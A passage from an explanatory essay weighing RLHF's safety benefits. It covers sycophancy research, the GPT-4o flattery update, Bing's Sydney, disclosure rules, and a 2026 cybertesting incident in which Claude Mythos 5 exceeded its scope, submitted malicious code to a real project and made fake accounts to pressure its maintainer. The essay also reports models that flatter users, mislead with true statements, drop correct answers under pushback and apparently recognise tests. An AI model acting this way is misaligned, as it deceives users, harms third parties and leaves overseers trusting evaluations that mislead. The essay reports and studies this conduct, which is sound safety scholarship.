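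In another experiment, reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), approval and misleading language both increased after RLHF. More than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead) became more frequent on a test called Marketplace. This supports the third premise more than the fourth, because counting evasive phrases does not show how many evaluators formed a false belief.

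### Where sycophancy comes from

If models are sycophantic before anyone trains them on approval, RLHF may not have caused the sycophancy attributed to it. Casper and colleagues noted that base models are sycophantic too and that RLHF's share of the responsibility "remains unclear". Later studies variously traced the behaviour to pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that these studies measured two different behaviours. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to test 13 saved versions of openly available models from five families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions ranged from base models, through supervised fine-tuning (in which a model imitates example answers) and preference optimisation, to the final release. These families used a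 direct alignment algorithm for preference optimisation, so the comparison is more about preference training in general than RLHF in the strict sense.

For each question, they measured the model's lead, which is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of a particular wrong answer. They then inserted a statement favoring the wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the lead shrank, which they call the push. The wrong answer can overtake the model's own only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

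Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt. A professor's statement influenced base models more than a statement from a stranger known to be usually wrong, and later training mostly kept this order. They checked ten comparisons of this kind across model families and datasets, and the direction was the same in the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, so part of what looks like deference is a simpler tendency to repeat what is in the prompt.

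Yao and colleagues tested whether models would abandon correct answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, but released models abandoned more than half of those held with low confidence and between 6% and 52% of those held with the highest confidence. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it in 61–100% of cases. They chose it in only 12–52% of cases when the same sentence came before the question.

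This sycophancy had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference optimisation then reduced it in the Tülu-3 model family, but in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. Training on approval is therefore not necessary for sycophancy and does not always increase it, which fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that the reward can favour either sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers. Critics can still make the narrower argument that optimisation amplifies whatever errors the reward favours, wherever they came from, but a chatbot's sycophancy is not by itself evidence that RLHF caused it.

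Yao and colleagues' measurements also show that a test can give false assurance even when no one is asked for approval. Post-training made the models' leads for their answers two to twenty times as large, while accuracy changed much less. Suppose a claim has a push of 2. A base model with a lead of 1 may switch to the wrong answer, while its post-trained version with a lead of 5 will not, though both give the claim the same weight. A tester who counts changed answers will record greater resistance to influence. The larger lead also makes the model's mistakes harder to correct, and it gave most of these models little protection once the user objected in a second message.

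The study measured only the first letter of each answer in two-turn conversations, so models that reason at length before answering may behave differently. One released model, Qwen2.5 Instruct, was better than its base model at keeping its firmest answers when a specific alternative was named. This kind of capitulation therefore seems to depend on the training recipe and is not an unavoidable result of post-training.

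### What good test results can show

Developers can look for errors without relying on ratings, by running automated audits, monitoring how a model is used and hiring people to attack it. Any of these may catch errors that raters miss, and where they do, the fourth premise fails. But a model can also pass a test because the test differs from the situation that matters.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found an example in July 2026 while testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst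 case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Raters who saw only the answers to the direct questions would have had no reason to mark them down. But a question about an attack is a different prompt from an opportunity to carry one out, so good behaviour on the first is evidence about the second only as far as the model generalises between them.

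Mythos 5 also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. AISI found that telling it the people were real did not lower the rate of attacks, which weakens the excuse that it would have behaved better had it known. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also remarked more often that they were being tested, so their lower rate could reflect either better conduct or better recognition of tests. These results count against inferring that a model will act safely because its answers are acceptable, whatever training method produced them, but not against RLHF in particular, since Anthropic trains its models in several ways.

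Developers' safety arguments depend partly on tests like these. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Its reasons included that the models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities, that an alignment assessment made severe undiscovered misalignment unlikely, and that other safeguards would probably limit the damage. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believed.

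In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, with safeguards and alignment training contributing less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing it.

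Their doubt about the methods matters more for later models than for the ones they assessed. A model's limited capabilities protect people however it is disposed to behave, but that protection shrinks as models improve. If the tests would give much the same results at a higher level of risk, good results on a more capable model will not show whether another safeguard has replaced that protection.

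## How critics and defenders weigh RLHF's usefulness in products

People's approval of a chatbot's answers can be very valuable to the company that sells it, even when that approval proves little about safety. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) provided early evidence of this with InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human feedback. Raters compared answers to prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, and preferred those of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the RLHF version's answers about 85% of the time, or about 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions.

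Improving the largest model by fine-tuning it on demonstrations and then on feedback took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's original training had needed. A small model that customers like also costs less to run than a large one.

Some of the gains also mattered for safety. When a task required the model to rely on a supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers. But when prompted to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions, including harmful ones. During training, Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to put helpfulness to the user first.

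The win rates also depend on who the raters were. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI chose raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers, and about half were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34. Ouyang and colleagues checked their results with raters who had supplied no training data and found similar preferences. This makes it less likely that the model had learned only the tastes of the raters who trained it, although the new raters were also contractors.

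### The charge of capabilities capture

When Casper and colleagues announced their survey, they wrote that RLHF seemed to have undergone a sort of "capabilities capture," in which its effect on what models can do had become more prominent than its effect on safety. The survey itself is milder and does not use the phrase. In it, they write that RLHF will probably keep a major role in AI, and they ask that its successes not hide its limitations. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient, argues more bluntly that the field is working on the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for" and is poorly equipped to deal with widespread, concrete suffering.

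The charge would be easier to assess if researchers could separate progress in safety from progress in general ability. Ren and colleagues tried to do this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including tests of human preference that developers use as evidence of alignment. A laboratory could therefore train a larger model and report its higher preference score as progress in alignment, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

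The study did not find the same pattern on every test. More capable models were less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they knew more. The study also compares different models, so it cannot show how much any one model gained from RLHF. A model that makes fewer medical mistakes is safer for its users, even if the improvement comes from greater capability. The finding undermines a narrower claim, that a high preference score shows a developer's safety work succeeded.

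### How much RLHF sped up the industry

Harsher critics charge that RLHF made the world less safe by making AI profitable sooner. Christiano answered this charge in January 2023. Casper and colleagues quote his description of RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. He had in mind methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other systems' work. Both need a way to learn from expensive human judgments. Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought such learning was impractical, so few of them were interested in what might go wrong with it.

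Christiano also answered the worry that RLHF hides problems by removing their symptoms. He argued that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them against weak raters and check the results with stronger ones. Wen and colleagues used a version of the second approach, rewarding persuasive answers and comparing them with known correct ones. Christiano also conceded to critics that progress in RLHF does not automatically mean progress in alignment.

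Christiano argued that training a model to imitate example answers was nearly as useful commercially as RLHF, and that other companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their revenue. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for AI safety research, disagreed. ChatGPT had just become very popular, and he thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. Christiano gave more weight to the chat interface, free access and improvements in the underlying model since GPT-3.

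Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano first thought the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but was probably happy to accept it once he learned how broad a total Habryka meant, because it implied a rise of only 2–5%. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly towards general intelligence than most AI spending, and he feared a race between Google and Microsoft.

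Both ranges cover the whole ChatGPT release, and Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of the product's impact. Halving both ranges gives half a week to two weeks on Christiano's figures and four to eight weeks on Habryka's, though Christiano would presumably use a smaller share. These are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can check them.

The claim about imitation is easier to test. Casper and colleagues cite several supervised methods whose results are competitive with RLHF. One cited paper, *LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), trained a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases. The base models differed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but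 it supports Christiano's view that imitation could produce answers people liked.

Zhou and colleagues also warned that their model was less robust than commercial ones, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. A model's fitness for release as a product depends on avoiding embarrassing answers as well as on pleasing the typical user. Imitation might therefore nearly match RLHF on ordinary requests and still produce a chatbot too unreliable for a company to release.

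Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot was an example. In February 2023 the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist. In *19th February 2023*, Willison (2023) relayed the writer Gwern Branwen's suggestion that Microsoft had licensed an advanced OpenAI model before it received the RLHF training used for ChatGPT, then hurried to release it before Google could respond. If so, Sydney shows roughly what a strong model was like as a product without RLHF.

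Branwen was speculating, though, and the comparison has other weaknesses. Sydney could search the web, so users could plant text for it to find. A rushed supervised dataset might also have been poor. Another participant in the dispute noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. Microsoft first responded by limiting conversations to five turns, which required no new training. The episode shows that bad behaviour can threaten a product, but it is weak evidence that only RLHF could have prevented Sydney's behaviour.

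Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work, not only RLHF, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, however well intentioned it is. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence is that it would give people more power and make dangerous technologies easier to build. On that view, even a perfectly obedient model could be dangerous, and making models obedient would help to sell them. Christiano's defence doesn't fully answer this argument, because it treats the failure to control AI as the problem that RLHF helps researchers to study.

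### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described in detail a case in which commercial signals and safety concerns diverged. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that month and more fully in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* in May.

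The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen without any single signal getting worse. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction one point above flattery, while the users' signal scores flattery two points above the correction. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the correction leads by 0.7 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2). If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, flattery leads by 0.2 points and training starts to favour it.

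Before release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the behaviour of a small group of users given the new version with that of everyone else, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no dedicated test tracking sycophancy before deployment, so it had no sycophancy results to weigh against the good ones. The company released the model and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

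Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that cost would push companies to collect free feedback from product users, and that such data could be biased. The GPT-4o case fits this warning well. It also fits the argument about false assurance, because the A/B test measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward. But OpenAI's account also gives defenders some support, since another part of the training reward had been restraining sycophancy and the company could reverse the damage within days.

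The reversal was quick because the fault was obvious, and users posted absurd examples of flattery within hours. A model that slightly overstated the merits of each user's business plan might have passed the same tests and stayed in service for months. OpenAI later said it would treat behaviour problems, including sycophancy, as reasons to block a release even when its measurements looked good.

### Safety as a property of institutions

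People at a company decided to overrule the testers, and no reward model could have made that decision for them. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues (2025) make this kind of criticism in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, which covers training on feedback from both people and AI systems. They argue that the three goals in their title are vague and can conflict, and that developers leave the conflicts for raters or written principles to settle.

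Critics also describe a conflict between user-friendliness and deception. A chatbot that apologises, expresses sympathy and calls itself "I" is pleasant to use, and raters may well reward this manner. But it can also lead users to think that someone understands them or stands behind the advice, which harms those who trust the system more than its reliability justifies. Checking for false statements would not detect this problem if every sentence is accurate.

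Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues draw on system safety, an engineering tradition that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of machines, operators, managers and regulators. A hospital that uses a chatbot to sort patients can be unsafe even if the chatbot works as designed, for example because nobody has the authority to overrule it. By the same reasoning, an imperfect model may be acceptable where staff check its output and can stop using it.

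Casper and colleagues raise related concerns that would remain even if RLHF produced better answers. They cite a report that OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour for mentally and emotionally demanding work, and they argue that the burdens and benefits of RLHF, and influence over it, should be shared fairly. They also compare combining raters' preferences to democracy. Democracies generally fail to satisfy everyone, but people tend to find them more acceptable than less democratic systems, so the fairness of the procedure matters as well as the result.

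The sociotechnical critique is conceptual. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues do not measure how often friendliness misleads users or how much an institutional safeguard helps. Institutions also cannot replace knowledge of the model, because a manager with the authority to stop a release still needs evidence that something is wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI had that authority, but it had only a vague impression from a few testers to go on.

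### More safeguards and more disclosure

Casper and colleagues recommend keeping RLHF and adding defence in depth, meaning several safety measures that fail in different ways, so that one catches what another misses. They suggest training against hostile inputs, flagging abnormal ones, filtering or labelling the original training text, and studying a model's internal workings. They also want internal and external audits.

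Casper and colleagues attach a caveat: many of RLHF's problems affect other methods, so measures with unrelated failures may be hard to find. Suppose two safeguards each miss a share p of harmful outputs, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful outputs and their misses are unrelated, 1% get through both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get through, and with a correlation of 1, 10% do, so the second safeguard adds nothing. If a harm classifier is trained on the same raters' judgments as the reward model, its misses would probably be highly correlated with the reward model's. The correlation would be much lower for a restriction on the model's network access, which works whether or not anyone notices that an output is harmful.

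Outsiders cannot estimate these correlations without knowing how a developer trained and tested its model. Casper and colleagues therefore list what companies should disclose when they use RLHF for high-stakes applications:

| Subject | What to disclose | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | Pretraining data, choice and training of raters, choice of examples, type of feedback, quality control | Bias, poisoned data, careless or unrepresentative judgments |
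| Reward model | How it was fitted, how it treats disagreement, results of tests and attacks | Misspecification, minority views treated as noise |
| Policy | Results of tests and attacks, including tests for risky capabilities | Harmful behaviour, ability to deceive people |
| Wider safeguards | Audits, expected failures, plans for monitoring and correction | Risks that nobody is responsible for handling |

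Casper and colleagues acknowledge that publishing some details could help others build dangerous models, and they propose giving those details privately to auditors. Following their disclosure list would have revealed part of what went wrong with GPT-4o, including the use of feedback from a public product. But the list is written for a single reward model and omits how a developer weighs several reward signals, which was central to OpenAI's explanation. An updated list would need to cover those weights, along with the rubrics and AI judges that now supply some of the reward.

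Companies have sometimes voluntarily disclosed much about their RLHF training. Ouyang and colleagues published their raters' instructions, demographics and how often they agreed, along with the formula for fitting the reward model. A year later, OpenAI left the training method and dataset construction out of its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, citing competition and safety. More recent documents, such as Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it, give outsiders more information about the wider safeguards.

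The law now covers some of the items on this list. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required most providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, main design choices, data and what the model is designed to optimise. Documentation for models that pose systemic risk must also cover evaluation results and adversarial testing. Regulators can request these documents, but providers need not publish them in full. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the role of outside evaluators. It does not specifically require them to describe their raters or reward models. A European regulator may therefore be able to learn what a chatbot's training rewarded, but users still depend on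 what the company chooses to tell them.
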